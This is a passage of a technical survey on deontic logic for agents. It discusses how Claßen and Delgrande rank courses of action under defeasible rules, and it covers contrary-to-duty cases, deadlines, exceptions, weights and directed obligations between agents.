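- Rule 1: (t; h) × (⊤; ⊤) ≡ t; h, which the agent can execute.
- Rule 2: (t; h) × (⊤; h) ≡ t; h, which the agent can execute.
- Rule 3: (t; h) × (⊤; not-h) ≡ ⊥, because the second action would have to be both helping and not helping.

Only rule 3 is exceptional, so R1 contains only that rule. An agent that stays at home without telling anyone meets the rule's condition and complies with it. The rule is therefore not exceptional for R1, and R2 is empty. As before, reading stands for any action that is neither telling nor helping.

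| Course | Rules broken | First set it complies with | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| tell, then help | none | R0 | 0 |
| read, then help | 2 | R1 | 1 |
| read, then read | 1 | R1 | 1 |
| tell, then read | 1 and 3 | R2 | 2 |

These breaches are the same as the numbered violations in the repaired version of Meyer's translation, but the order among the courses of action now follows from the rules. The best course is to tell and then help. The best course without help is to say nothing, as Chisholm's third sentence requires.

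### Unannounced help

The ranking treats helping without telling the same as doing neither, because any course of action that does not begin with telling has rank 1, whatever follows. This seems wrong if the neighbour's roof is leaking, since an agent that has forgotten to telephone would have no reason to go and help.

Counting violated rules does not break the tie, even if we count separately at each level of exceptionality. Rules 1 and 2 are on the lowest level and rule 3 is on the next. Helping unannounced and staying at home silently each violate one rule on the lowest level and none on the next.

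In Hansson's semantics, Chisholm's sentences require the combination of telling the neighbour and helping to rank first. If the agent stays at home, saying nothing must rank above falsely promising to come. Helping unannounced can rank anywhere below first, even last. Last place may be right if the neighbour has a fierce dog that must be locked up before visitors arrive.

A designer who thinks that unannounced help is better than none can add a fourth rule, not-tell ⇒a help. With this rule the calculation goes as follows:

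1. M(R0) is still t; h. Rules 3 and 4 are both exceptional, since neither condition is compatible with telling and then helping.
2. M(R1) simplifies to ⊤; h. Rule 3 is exceptional again, but rule 4 is not, because the agent can help without having told.
3. R2 contains only rule 3, and R3 is empty.

The rank is now 0 for telling and helping, 1 for helping without telling, 2 for doing neither, and 3 for telling without helping. Under the opposite rule, not-tell ⇒a not-help, helping without telling has rank 2 and doing neither has rank 1.

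So the tie reflects what the three rules leave open, and the method can express either preference. But the ranking treats alternatives as equally good when the rules do not decide between them, and the designer gets no warning that a rule is missing. The gap is easy to spot with three rules but might be hard to spot with thirty.

### Help within a number of steps

Both new arrows require the second action to follow the first immediately. But the agent may need supplies from a hardware store before it can help the neighbour. If it tells the neighbour, buys the supplies and then helps, its second action is buying, so the sequence counts as telling and not helping, which is the worst pair in the table.

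In their 2021 sequel, Claßen and Delgrande replace the fixed position with a horizon of k steps. They define two programs:

- ◇k δ, "within k steps, eventually δ", is a choice among doing δ at the first step, at the second, and so on up to the k-th.
- □k δ, "during k steps, always δ", is δ repeated k times.

For example, ◇3 help is help + (⊤; help) + (⊤; ⊤; help). Each program is the other's dual, so failing to help within three steps is the same as not helping at any of the three. The choices in ◇3 help have different lengths. The 2020 definitions could not combine such choices, but ESGL can because it uses infinite traces.

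Chisholm's rules become:

1. ⊤ ⇒ ◇k help
2. ◇k help ⇒ tell
3. not-◇k help ⇒ not-tell

The calculation works as before. Rule 3 is the only exceptional rule. A course of action has rank 0 if the agent tells at the first step and helps within k steps, because it then complies with every rule. It has rank 1 if its first action is not telling, and rank 2 if the agent tells first but does not help in time.

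The table shows what changes when k goes from 2 to 3.

| First three actions | Rank for k = 2 | Rank for k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| tell, help, read | 0 | 0 |
| tell, buy supplies, help | 2 | 0 |
| read, help, read | 1 | 1 |
| read, tell, help | 1 | 1 |
| tell, read, read | 2 | 2 |

The paper gives rank 0 to courses in which the agent tells at step 0, the first step, and helps at some step from 1 to k. The upper limit is a misprint for k − 1, because the last choice in ◇k help consists of k − 1 arbitrary actions followed by help. For k = 3, help must come by step 2, the third action, but the printed range also allows the fourth. The rest of the paper agrees with the definition of ◇k help. Claßen and Delgrande remark that k = 2 gives exactly the 2020 ranking, in which help has to be the second action, and their formula for k = 3 counts help only one or two steps after telling.

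The horizon also helps with the two errands that left every action without a rank, dusting the shelf and watering the plant. The rules ⊤ ⇒ ◇2 dust(shelf) and ⊤ ⇒ ◇2 water(plant) are compatible, since the robot can do one errand after the other. But because their condition is ⊤, both rules apply again at every step, and the robot would never finish. Adding a test to the condition avoids this, as in (Dusty(shelf)?; ⊤) ⇒ ◇2 dust(shelf), which requires nothing once the shelf is clean.

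Telling has no such slack in Chisholm's rules, which is why reading, telling and then helping has rank 1. Writing ◇3 help ⇒ ◇3 tell would go too far, because the agent could help first and tell afterwards. For k = 3, two rules in place of rule 2 give the right result:

- ◇2 help ⇒ tell: if the agent helps within two steps, it tells at the first.
- ◇3 help ⇒ ◇2 tell: if the agent helps within three steps, it tells within two.

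Together, these rules require the agent to tell before it first helps, without fixing the step. Their number grows with k, so the approach is practical only for short horizons.

Claßen and Delgrande present ◇k help as a simple notion of intention, in which an agent that intends to help has committed itself to doing so in the foreseeable future. But the formula is true of a course only if the agent helps in time. Suppose one agent promises help and sets out, but a flooded road delays it, while another promises help with no intention of going. Both told but did not help, so both have rank 2. Ranking courses this way is reasonable for choosing among plans, where the agent controls whether it carries out its intentions, but poor for assigning blame afterwards. Claßen and Delgrande want to add beliefs and more sophisticated intentions in future work.

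### Deadlines

A horizon is measured in actions, but most deadlines refer to dates or events. The neighbour may need help the same day, however many actions the agent performs before evening. Claßen and Delgrande call their method crude in this respect. They suggest adding an explicit measure of time, or letting any condition serve as a deadline, following Jan Broersen's operator M(ρ ≤ δ), which means that an agent is motivated to achieve ρ before δ becomes true. For example, the agent might want to repair the roof before it starts to rain. No fixed k can express this, because nobody knows how many actions the agent can perform before it rains.

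Deontic logicians had by then studied deadlines for decades. Broersen, Dignum and colleagues (2004) did so in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines*. Earlier, Dignum and Kuiper (1997), in *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines*, treated an agent's agenda as a set of duties with times attached, some due before a deadline and others as soon as possible. A duty to act as soon as possible is another that does not specify a number of steps. Rules with a horizon can at best approximate it by ranking earlier performance above later performance.

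Counting steps also assumes that time is divided into steps. Dignum and Kuiper (1998), in *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic*, found that actions and obligations are fairly easy to combine in discrete time, but that the same definitions fail in dense time, where there is always another moment between any two. They moved to a framework in which time is dense and branches into different futures.

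The library rule is a good test of these proposals. Meyer and colleagues write it as

[borrow(p, b)] O(return(p, b))≤3weeks.

Suppose a person p who borrows a book b ought to return it within three weeks. The 2020 rule borrow(b) ⇒a return(b) would be useless, since p would have to return the book before doing anything else. With a horizon, the rule becomes borrow(b) ⇒ ◇k return(b), but k counts actions rather than weeks. A borrower might perform thousands of actions in three weeks, so k might have to be in the thousands, and the expanded program has k alternatives.

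The rule must also require that the book returned is the one borrowed. Meyer's formula ensures this by using b in both places. If a conditional instead has "pick some book and borrow it" on one side and "pick some book and return it" on the other, the two picks are independent, so returning any book would comply. The designer seems to need a separate rule for each book.

What should happen after a missed deadline is a further question. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, classify deadlines by the kind of norm involved, by whether the agent has to achieve something or maintain it, by whether there are sanctions, and by whether the duty persists after the deadline. The programs ◇k and □k cover the difference between achieving and maintaining. Persistence needs another rule, as in this pair:

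- ⊤ ⇒ ◇3 help
- not-◇3 help ⇒ ◇10 help

The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and it is exceptional because its condition violates the first rule. Helping within three steps has rank 0, helping later but within ten steps has rank 1, and not helping within ten steps has rank 2. Of these accounts, only the ranking method derives from the rules themselves that late help is worse than prompt help but better than none. The other accounts have better ways to specify the deadline.

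### One duty on a sequence, or several duties in sequence

Meyer's law for sequences splits a duty to knock and then open the door into a duty for each step. Wyner (2006), in *A Functional Program for Agents, Actions, and Deontic Specifications*, objects that this treats one duty as two. With two duties, the robot can violate one and fulfil the other, whereas a single duty to perform the whole sequence is violated by a failure at either step.

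Wyner's program simulates agents that act under contracts. Whenever an agent fulfils or violates a duty, the program records who acted, what they did, and which duty it affected. This allows three readings of the duty to knock and then open:

- *Distributive.* The robot first has a duty to knock. Once it has knocked, it acquires a duty to open the door. A violation of either duty has its own marker. This is Meyer's reading.
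- *Collective.* There is a single duty to perform the sequence, with one marker for fulfilling it and one for violating it.
- *Interruptible.* There is again a single duty, but the program follows it step by step. Not knocking violates the duty to perform the sequence. After a knock, opening the door fulfils that duty and not opening it violates it.

Wyner considers the interruptible reading the most important for contracts. Under this reading, the other party can see that the contract is broken as soon as the first step fails, and that failure still counts as a breach of the whole.

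The 2020 rules cannot reproduce this distinction. One could try to write a sequence of duties as ⊤ ⇒b knock and knock ⇒a open, or as ⊤ ⇒b knock and ⊤ ⇒a open, which requires both steps whatever happens. In both cases M(R0) is knock; open and no rule is exceptional, so knocking and then opening has rank 0 and every other pair has rank 1. A rank measures how bad a course of action is but does not identify which duty the robot broke, so the rank alone cannot determine what the robot owes in compensation.

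Wyner also rejects the assumption that an agent violates a duty by doing anything other than the required action. The program instead calculates a specific opposite for an action, which has the same preconditions but reverses one of the action's effects. The opposite of leaving a room, for example, is remaining in it. All other actions are neutral, so if Bill has to deliver pizzas for an hour, he does not violate his duty every time he does something else.

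This solves the hardware store problem differently. Buying supplies is not the opposite of helping, so it does not violate the duty, and no horizon is needed. But an agent that keeps finding neutral things to do may never help and never violate its duty. Wyner argues that times are not essential to duties on actions, though a duty like helping a neighbour seems to need some time limit.

### Rules that look back over the whole history

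A basic action theory normally has the *Markov property*, which means that an action's preconditions and effects depend only on the situation in which the agent performs it. Alfredo Gabaldon extended the situation calculus to drop this requirement, so axioms can also refer to earlier situations. *Specifying an Obligation Taxonomy in the Non-Markovian Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2025) uses this extension to define several kinds of duty, taken from work on whether business processes comply with regulations.

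| Kind of duty | When it is in force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | in one situation, but not just before or after | the condition is true in that situation |
| Achievement | throughout an interval | the condition is true at least once |
| Maintenance | throughout an interval | the condition is true the whole time |
| Perdurant | throughout an interval with a deadline inside it | the condition becomes true by the deadline, but the duty outlasts a missed deadline |

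An agent can fulfil a *pre-emptive* achievement duty before it comes into force, as when a customer pays a bill before it arrives, but has to fulfil a *non-pre-emptive* one while it is in force. Returning a borrowed book is an example of a perdurant duty, since a late borrower still has to bring it back.

These distinctions are finer than those of the other accounts, and the theory also records the time at which each action occurs. An axiom can define a book as overdue when the history contains an act of borrowing it more than 21 days ago and no later act of returning it. An ordinary action theory would need a fluent to keep track of the loan date. Axioms about past actions can also require that the neighbour has been told at *some* earlier point, whereas the 2020 rules require telling just before. However, the theory does not rank violations, so it cannot express that staying at home silently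 is better than making a false promise.

Several of the violation conditions look misprinted and need correction. The condition for non-pre-emptive duties has "and" where it needs "if ... then", so it requires every situation to lie inside the interval. The condition for maintenance duties covers the situations before the interval instead of those inside it.

The definitions also have two faults that are more than misprints. First, a maintenance duty is defined to exist only if its condition is true throughout the interval, so it can never be violated. If a door that ought to stay locked overnight is open at midnight, the definition implies that there was no duty to keep it locked. Non-pre-emptive duties have the same problem. Second, the violation condition for a punctual duty requires only that the required sentence is false, so every false sentence counts as a violated duty, even if nobody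 was obliged to make it true. The obvious remedy for both is to define a duty without requiring its fulfilment, and a violation as a duty that is in force but not fulfilled.

Maintenance duties have the same problem as standing prohibitions, because the taxonomy uses the account of obligation in which a duty ends once its condition is true.

The last kind in the taxonomy is a *compensated* duty, which an agent has violated and then made up for. Kalala and colleagues introduce a compensation action that has to occur whenever a violation makes it possible, much as a dropped ball has to fall. For simplicity, they assume that nobody violates a duty to compensate. A late borrower therefore always pays the fine, and the theory does not cover one who refuses. The conditionals of 2020 and 2021 can add a further rule for that case, as they do for the robot that ought to move the vase slowly if it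 fails to move it gently.

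## Do the rankings give the right verdicts?

A designer writes a rule such as "do not murder" once, and it applies to everything the agent will ever do, but an agent about to act needs a verdict on the options it has now. Claßen and Delgrande derive verdicts from the rules using a preference relation over situations. They write σ ≺ σ′ if σ is better than σ′, which means that the ranks of the steps in σ add up to a lower total than those in σ′.

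A way of doing δ is best under this relation if no other way leads to a better situation. A program γ is obligatory given δ when it covers all of the best ways and no others, and permitted when it covers only best ways.

The situations under comparison share the agent's whole past. Earlier misdeeds add the same amount to every total and cancel out, so a murderer and a saint get the same verdict on what to do next. If δ is a single action, only the rank of that action matters, and the definitions imply a formula for the verdict. Let R0, R1 and so on be the sets of rules that remain after each round of sorting. The obligatory program is

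M(Ri) × δ, for the smallest i for which the agent can execute it.

In Forrester's example, the formula yields refraining from murder (M(R0)) if δ is any action at all, and gentle murder (M(R1) × δ) if δ is murder.

### One verdict at a time

Two programs that are both obligatory given δ must lead to exactly the same situations, so each condition has at most one obligatory program, apart from different ways of writing it. This resolves Ross's puzzle: if the agent ought to mail the letter, "mail it or burn it" cannot also be obligatory. It is not permitted either, because the agent could act on that permission by burning the letter.

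This kind of permission is stricter than the everyday kind. Suppose the only rule is that if the robot closes the library door, it ought to close it gently. Closing the door gently is permitted, but closing the door is not, because slamming it is one way of closing it. A librarian asked "May I close the door?" would normally say yes and expect the robot to be gentle.

Having a unique verdict also causes a problem. With the rules "do not murder" and "do not steal", as with the vase and the doorbell, the only true verdict is to do neither, so "the agent ought not to murder" is false by itself. With thirty independent prohibitions, the only true verdict excludes all thirty kinds of action at once, and each of the thirty separate statements is false.

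This would not affect a planner that only searches for low ranks, but a person who asks the system whether it ought to refrain from murder would get a strange answer. Claßen and Delgrande list prohibition among the notions that their preference relation can define, but they do not define it. A natural definition is that γ is forbidden given δ if no way of doing γ is among the best ways of doing δ. Murder and theft are then each forbidden. This definition is the same as Bengt Hansson's condition for an obligation to do not-γ, so it brings inheritance back, but in a harmless form. For example, if it is forbidden not to mail the letter, then it is also forbidden to neither mail nor burn it, but nobody would take that as permission to burn it.

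S. O. Hansson's *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* (2004) assumes that anything better than a permitted option is also permitted, so actions can be permitted without being the best available. This approach avoids the paradoxes of standard deontic logic, but it leaves open which preference relation best suits norms. Claßen and Delgrande use rational closure, which has problems with exceptions.

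### Why one ought not to eat pizza

Claßen and Delgrande test their method on an example adapted from John Horty. When eating, one ought not to eat with one's hands, but when eating pizza, one ought to. Let e stand for eating anything, c for eating anything without using the hands, p for eating pizza, and ph for eating pizza with the hands. The rules are e ⇒ c and p ⇒ ph, and together they give

M(R0) ≡ (not-e + c) × (not-p + ph) ≡ not-e + (c × not-p).

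So an agent can comply with both rules only by eating nothing or by eating something other than pizza without using the hands. Nobody can eat pizza and comply with both, so the pizza rule is exceptional. It is the only rule in R1, and R2 is empty.

| Next action | Rule it breaks | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| not eating | none | 0 |
| eating other food without the hands | none | 0 |
| eating pizza with the hands | general rule | 1 |
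| eating other food with the hands | general rule | 1 |
| eating pizza without the hands | pizza rule | 2 |

The paper lists rank 2 for eating food other than pizza with the hands, but its definitions seem to give rank 1. Eating a steak with the hands breaks the general rule, so it does not comply with R0. R1 contains only the pizza rule, which does not apply to steak, so the action complies with R1 and has rank 1.

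For someone who is already going to eat pizza, the verdict is right, since the best way to eat it is with the hands. But even eating it with the hands has rank 1. Claßen and Delgrande concede that their ranking implies that one generally ought not to eat pizza, which they call "perhaps undesired" and attribute to their use of rational closure. If the corrected rank is right, the result is worse than they concede, because eating pizza with the hands is then exactly as bad as eating steak with the hands, although only the first is good manners.

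The ranking would make sense if the rules described what people usually do. If people normally eat without their hands and normally eat pizza with them, then eating pizza must be unusual. Delgrande accepts this inference for normality but rejects it for norms, because an exception to a rule of etiquette is no reason to avoid the exceptional case.

Replacing rational closure with another ranking will not necessarily help. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, calls the mistake the "fallacy of the prohibited exception" and follows Horty in tracing it to Hansson's truth condition itself. Suppose one of the best actions overall were a way of eating pizza. By the general rule, it would not involve the hands. But it would also be among the best ways of eating pizza, which all involve the hands by the pizza rule. So none of the best actions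 can be a way of eating pizza, whatever method produced the ranking.

### Exceptions that depend on the circumstances

The pizza exception depends on what the agent does. Many exceptions depend on the state of the world instead, and with these the method can fail to give any verdict. Delgrande has an example of a first-aid agent. If a patient is overheated, the agent should give them water. If the patient is overheated and has a decreased level of consciousness, it should not, because the patient might inhale the water. As rules about actions, these become:

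- (Hot?; ⊤) ⇒ water
- (Hot ∧ ¬Alert?; ⊤) ⇒ not-water

If the patient is alert, the second rule requires nothing, and giving water has rank 0. If the patient is hot and barely conscious, both tests succeed, so both rules apply to the agent's next action. No action can be both giving water and not giving water, so both rules are exceptional. As when the robot had two errands, no action has a rank, so the agent gets no guidance about a patient who might choke.

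In ordinary rational closure, the more specific rule would override the general one, because in some possible worlds the patient is hot and alert, and the general rule causes no conflict there. Claßen and Delgrande test whether a rule is exceptional from the agent's current situation, where the patient's condition is already fixed, so the general rule looks no more general than its exception. A designer can avoid this by writing the exception into the general rule, as in (Hot ∧ Alert?; ⊤) ⇒ water, but defeasible rules were meant to make such rewriting unnecessary.

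### Adding up the ranks

A rank depends on how specific the broken rules are, not on how serious the breach is. Suppose one agent must follow the rules about both murder and eating. The general rules are on the lowest level, and the gentleness rule and the pizza rule are on the next. Gentle murder and eating steak with one's hands then have rank 1, while brutal murder and eating pizza with a fork have rank 2. If this agent had to choose between eating pizza with a fork and murdering someone gently, it would choose the murder because it has the lower rank.

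Summing the ranks over a course of action lets several lesser violations equal a worse one. If the rules cover any victim, two gentle murders (1 + 1) are as bad as one brutal murder (2), although most people would think two deaths worse than one. Eating two steaks by hand is also as bad as one brutal murder. How many lesser violations equal a worse one also depends on how many fallback rules the designer wrote. If we add a rule that a murderer who is not gentle should at least be quick, a murder that is neither gentle nor quick has rank 3 and is as bad as three gentle ones rather than two. A designer who added that rule probably wouldn't intend this change.

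One defence of the sum is that it is 0 only if no step breaks a rule. When all the rules are prohibitions, an agent can usually find a plan with no violations, and then the exchange rate makes no difference.

Positive duties do not allow this. In Chisholm's example, a pair of consecutive actions has rank 0 if the agent tells and then helps, 1 if it does not tell first, and 2 if it tells and then does not help. A sequence of four actions contains three such pairs.

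| Course of action | Ranks of the pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| tell, help, tell, help | 0 + 1 + 0 | 1 |
| tell, help, wait, wait | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2 |
| wait, wait, wait, wait | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |

The duty to help applies again at every step, even after the agent has helped, so an agent that has told the neighbour, helped and sat down to rest keeps accumulating violations. No course of three or more actions has a total of 0, because the second action would have to be both helping, to complete the first pair, and telling, to begin the next. Over a hundred actions, the totals are 49 for alternating between telling and helping, 98 for helping once and then waiting, and 99 for never helping. Longer plans also tend to score worse than shorter ones. For example, waiting twice has a total of 1, which is better than telling, helping and then waiting twice.

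In their 2021 sequel, Claßen and Delgrande keep the sum and give the agent k steps in which to help. The duty still returns at every step. A step now has rank 0 if the agent tells (announces its visit) at that step and helps within k steps, and at least rank 1 if it does anything other than tell. As a new side effect, the best long-run policy is to tell as often as possible and help just in time. For k = 10, the ideal agent tells nine times, helps once, and starts again.

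As with the robot's errands, a test can end the duty once nobody needs help, which stops the endless helping: (NeedsHelp?; ⊤) ⇒a help. With the 2020 pairs, telling, helping and then waiting twice now totals 1, and four waits still total 3. That 1 comes from the pair "help, wait", which begins while the neighbour still needs help, so the rule requires the second action to be helping as well. But helping at once, without telling, and then waiting three times also totals 1, so the test does not make the announced visit better than the unannounced one. The "before" rule that requires telling never applies to the first action in a course, because nothing comes before it.

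### Counting violations level by level

Lexicographic closure, which Daniel Lehmann introduced in 1995, is the smallest change to the method. It sorts the rules into the same levels but counts how many rules an action breaks at each level. It compares actions at the most specific level first and uses less specific levels only to break ties.

Lexicographic closure corrects one weakness of the ranks. Suppose that ⊤ ⇒ mail and ⊤ ⇒ mail + burn are both rules. In Claßen and Delgrande's ranking, the second rule has no effect. Because mailing the letter complies with both rules, neither is exceptional, so everything except mailing has rank 1. Under lexicographic closure, burning the letter is second best because it breaks one rule, while leaving it on the table breaks two. Similarly, an agent that has broken one of two prohibitions still has a reason to obey the other.

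But lexicographic closure does not solve the problem with pizza. Eating pizza with the hands still breaks the general rule, and eating nothing breaks no rule. Parent makes the same point about Horty's original example, where the exception is asparagus. Lexicographic closure also still ranks gentle murder above eating pizza with a fork, because the pizza rule is on the more specific level.

### Letting exceptions override

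Delgrande changes what counts as a violation. One rule overrides another if its condition is strictly more specific and the two rules require incompatible things. When the more specific rule's condition is true, breaking the general rule does not count as a violation. Without using levels or numbers, the ranking then makes one possible world at least as good as another if every violation in it is also a violation in the other.

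Eating pizza with the hands now ranks as high as eating other food without them, so pizza is no longer ranked lower. The first-aid agent now gets a verdict because the comparison of conditions does not depend on the current patient's state. The rule against giving water overrides the rule to give it, so withholding water breaks only an overridden rule. If we extend the ordering to actions, it also handles the two errands, which had left every action without a rank. Dusting the shelf breaks only the rule about the plant, watering the plant breaks only the rule about the shelf, and any other action breaks both, so the robot may do either errand first.

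Delgrande's definition would give the wrong verdict if applied unchanged to action aspects. Delgrande treats being gentle and murdering as independent facts, so "be gentle" is compatible with "do not murder" and does not override it. In Claßen and Delgrande's formalism, a gentle murder is a kind of murder, so the two rules are incompatible, and the gentleness rule has the more specific condition. The definition would therefore make murder an exception to the prohibition on murder and rank a gentle murder as equal to no murder.

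Parent's definition prevents this with a further clause, which lets one rule override another only if the first rule's condition is compatible with what the second requires. The pizza rule may override the general one because one can eat pizza without using one's hands. Murdering is incompatible with refraining from murder, so the gentleness rule may not override the prohibition. The clause separates exceptions from contrary-to-duty rules, whereas rational closure treats the two alike.

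The following table compares the methods, using Delgrande's ordering with Parent's additional clause.

| Next action | Rank | Rules broken: specific, general | Violations that count for Delgrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| eating pizza with the hands | 1 | 0, 1 | none |
| eating steak with the hands | 1 | 0, 1 | general eating rule |
| eating pizza with a fork | 2 | 1, 0 | pizza rule |
| murdering gently | 1 | 0, 1 | prohibition on murder |
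| murdering, but not gently | 2 | 1, 1 | prohibition on murder, gentleness rule |

Delgrande's ordering is partial, so two options can be incomparable, which is different from being equally good. Helping the neighbour unannounced breaks the rule about telling, and staying at home silently breaks the rule about helping. Neither set of violations contains the other, so the ordering does not compare them. This seems more accurate than the tie in Claßen and Delgrande's ranking, since Chisholm's rules do not settle which option is better. It is less convenient for a planner, which can minimise a number but, with a partial ordering, would have to keep every option that no other option beats. The ordering also makes eating steak with the hands and murdering gently incomparable, which is still the wrong verdict.

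Parent also objects that the general duty not to eat with one's hands disappears as an unconditional obligation, an effect known as drowning. Once eating pizza with the hands is among the best options, one no longer keeps one's hands off the food in all of them. This is awkward for a system that checks compliance, because an agent can breach a duty only if it is in force. Delgrande could reply that the rule is still in the rule set and that he aims to find the best available outcome, not to list obligations.

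Parent's remedy is to rank worlds twice, once by how ideal they are, using Delgrande's method, and once by how normal they are, using Lehmann's. An obligation then depends on a comparison among the most normal worlds. Given that one is normally not served asparagus, "do not eat with your fingers" is true again, and "you ought not to be served asparagus" is still false. The designer must also supply rules about what is normal. Such rules are reasonable for a patient's level of consciousness, which the agent does not choose. It is less clear what it would mean for the agent's own next action to be abnormal while the agent is still choosing it.

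### Weights

None of these orderings can express that murder is worse than bad manners, because nothing in the form of the rules indicates it. Delgrande also considers giving each rule a positive whole-number weight and adding up the weights of the violations that count. In his example, eating with one's hands and not having a napkin on one's lap each have weight 1, and insulting the host's choice of wine has weight 4. Committing both small breaches is then better than insulting the wine. If the insult had weight 2, it would be as bad as the two small breaches together.

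Summing over several steps makes more sense with weights than with ranks. Suppose the prohibition on murder weighs 100, the gentleness rule 10, and each rule about eating 1. A gentle murder then has a total weight of 100, a brutal one 110, and two gentle ones 200. Another fallback rule would add its own weight without changing the total for gentle murders. The designer has to choose the weights, and Claßen and Delgrande might dislike that, since they objected to ranking violations by hand in Meyer's logic. But ten rules need only ten weights, rather than an order among 1,024 combinations.

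With any finite weights, enough small violations still outweigh a large one. At these weights, eating a hundred steaks by hand is as bad as one gentle murder. For such cases Delgrande has a qualitative version, in which the designer assigns each rule a rank of importance. No number of violations at a lower rank outweighs one at a higher rank. If the rule against killing ranks above the rule against eating with the hands, the order from best to worst is to do neither, to eat with the hands, to kill, and to do both. The two versions can also be combined, using weights to compare violations of the same rank.

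Delgrande compares single worlds, so a designer who uses his methods for plans must still decide how to combine the steps. Weights would not end the Chisholm agent's duty to keep helping, either. If the rule to help applies at every step, a heavier weight only increases the penalty for resting afterwards.

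## Obligations that one agent owes another

Claßen and Delgrande's 2020 rules apply to a single agent, whom the formulas do not name. For several agents, they suggest adding the performer to each action. We can then write deliver(seller, buyer) for the seller's delivery to the buyer. A rule can require this action, but it still does not specify to whom the seller owes it.

A directed obligation has a *bearer*, who must act, and a *counterparty*, who has a claim to the act and can press or waive it. The counterparty's identity matters when the bearer fails to act. If a seller takes a buyer's money and delivers nothing, the buyer can demand the goods or waive the claim, but a passer-by who thinks the seller ought to deliver can do neither. An obligation can be both directed and dyadic (conditional), as when the seller owes the buyer a delivery on condition that the buyer pays.

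### Duties and claims

Most accounts of directed obligation start from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. His analysis of 1913 is by far the most widely followed account of the form of rights, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*. Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for four different things. One of them is a claim, which always comes with someone else's duty. Sergot, in *Normative Positions*, writes the pairing as

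Right(x, y, F) ↔ Duty(y, x, F).

x has a right against y that y do F if and only if y owes x a duty to do F. For example, a landowner's right that you stay off the land is the same relation as your duty to the landowner to stay off it.

A second kind of right, a privilege, is the absence of a duty, and it also holds toward a particular agent. Markovich (2019), in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, quotes Hohfeld's example of a man who owns a salad and contracts with Y never to eat it. He no longer has the privilege of eating the salad with respect to Y, but he still has it with respect to everyone else. The other two kinds of right concern changes in these relations. A power is the ability to change someone's rights or duties, and an immunity is protection from someone else's power.

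The best-developed formal theory of these relations, by Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl, does not represent the counterparty, the agent to whom an obligation is owed. The theory adds an operator E, for "sees to it that", to standard deontic logic. If R means that a library book is back on time, OE_b R means that borrower b ought to see to it that the book is back on time. The formula does not specify whether b owes this to the library or to the next reader on the waiting list. Sergot's refinement of the theory distinguishes 255 relations that can hold between two agents with respect to one state of affairs, but none of them includes a counterparty.

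In *Obligations Directed from Bearers to Counterparts*, Herrestad and Krogh (1995) called this problem a loss of direction. As Markovich reports, they gave the operator one index for the bearer and one for the counterparty, and defined "i owes it to j to see to A" as the conjunction of "i bears an obligation to see to A" and "there is an obligation toward j that i see to A".

This definition seems too weak, because the two halves can come from different obligations. Suppose a builder promises a homeowner that a roofer will mend the roof, and the roofer promises the builder to mend it. The roofer is obliged to mend the roof, and there is an obligation toward the homeowner that the roofer mend it, so the definition implies that the roofer owes the homeowner the repair. But the roofer promised the homeowner nothing. We can avoid this by taking the operator with two indices as basic. Herrestad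 and Krogh noted that this would be enough to keep the direction of obligations, but they also wanted undirected obligations for cases in which it is unclear whether there is a counterparty. Below, O(x→y) F means that x owes it to y that F.

### Claimant or beneficiary

An index identifies the counterparty but does not settle what makes an agent the counterparty. One view is that it is the agent who benefits, and another is that it is the agent who may complain. These can be different agents. If a customer pays a florist to send flowers to a friend, the friend benefits, but it is the customer who may complain if the flowers don't arrive.

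Herrestad and Krogh take the first view, but specify that the obligation itself must benefit the counterparty, even if what it requires does not. Sergot thinks claimant and beneficiary are distinct notions, both worth having. Markovich calls the distinction artificial and observes that it has made no difference to anyone's formulas.

In *On the formal representation of rights relations*, Makinson (1986) informally describes the claimant view, on which x bears an obligation to y that F if and only if, in the case that F is not true, y has the power to initiate legal action against x. If we read the condition as a material implication, it is true whenever F is, so x would owe everyone whatever x in fact does. People can also sue when they were owed nothing, so the power to sue does not show that there was a duty. Sergot suggests that the lawsuit must have some expectation of success, but thinks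 it is very far from clear how to formalise that.

Markovich replaces the power to sue with a claim against the court:

O(x→y) E_x F ↔ □(if x does not see to F, then y has a claim that the court make x compensate for it).

The box means "it is legally necessary that" and removes the first problem. The formula also avoids the second problem, because a frivolous plaintiff can sue but has no claim to compensation. It covers young children too, who have claims but cannot go to court themselves. It mentions compensation instead of the original act because the deadline for that act has passed by the time a court is involved.

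Since the right-hand side contains another claim, the formula does not reduce claims to anything simpler, and Markovich does not intend it to. It also needs a restriction to prevent an endless series of claims against courts that fail to enforce earlier claims. The formula matters for contrary-to-duty obligations because, on this account, part of owing someone something is that a further duty follows if you fail.

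Some duties, such as the duty not to murder, do not seem directed at anyone. Markovich, in *Rights and Punishment*, treats an undirected duty as a set of directed duties, one owed to each other agent. In criminal law, everyone has a claim that nobody commit a felony and, if someone does, a claim that the court punish the offender. So if Smith murders Jones, everyone else still has a claim that the court punish Smith, even though Jones can no longer press one.

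Lindahl's own proposal, from 1994, is closer to Anderson's violation sentence. Let W(y, x) mean that y is wronged by x:

O(x→y) F = □(¬F → W(y, x)).

Sergot thinks this simple idea shows much promise. However, it rules out some ordinary conflicts if we also assume that every wrong is a violation, which Sergot considers natural to add, and that violations are avoidable, as Anderson assumes. Suppose a dishonest seller sells the same vase to two buyers. If the seller owes the vase to both, he wrongs at least one of them whoever gets it, so a violation is unavoidable. The assumptions therefore imply that he cannot owe the vase to both. Most people would say that he does owe it to both and is in trouble for that reason.

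### Commitments and their life cycle

Researchers who design software agents call directed obligations *commitments*, and Sergot notes that these are prominent in work on joint planning and communication between agents. In Munindar Singh's version, a commitment has a debtor, a creditor and a life cycle. The debtor usually creates it by making a promise, and can then discharge it by keeping the promise or cancel it by withdrawing. The creditor can also release the debtor. Pınar Yolum and Singh used such commitments to specify protocols for online trade in the event calculus, another logic of action and change.

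Each event in this life cycle is an action, so a successor state axiom can describe when a commitment exists. The following example of a sale is a new construction and does not come from any of these works. The first argument of each action is its performer:

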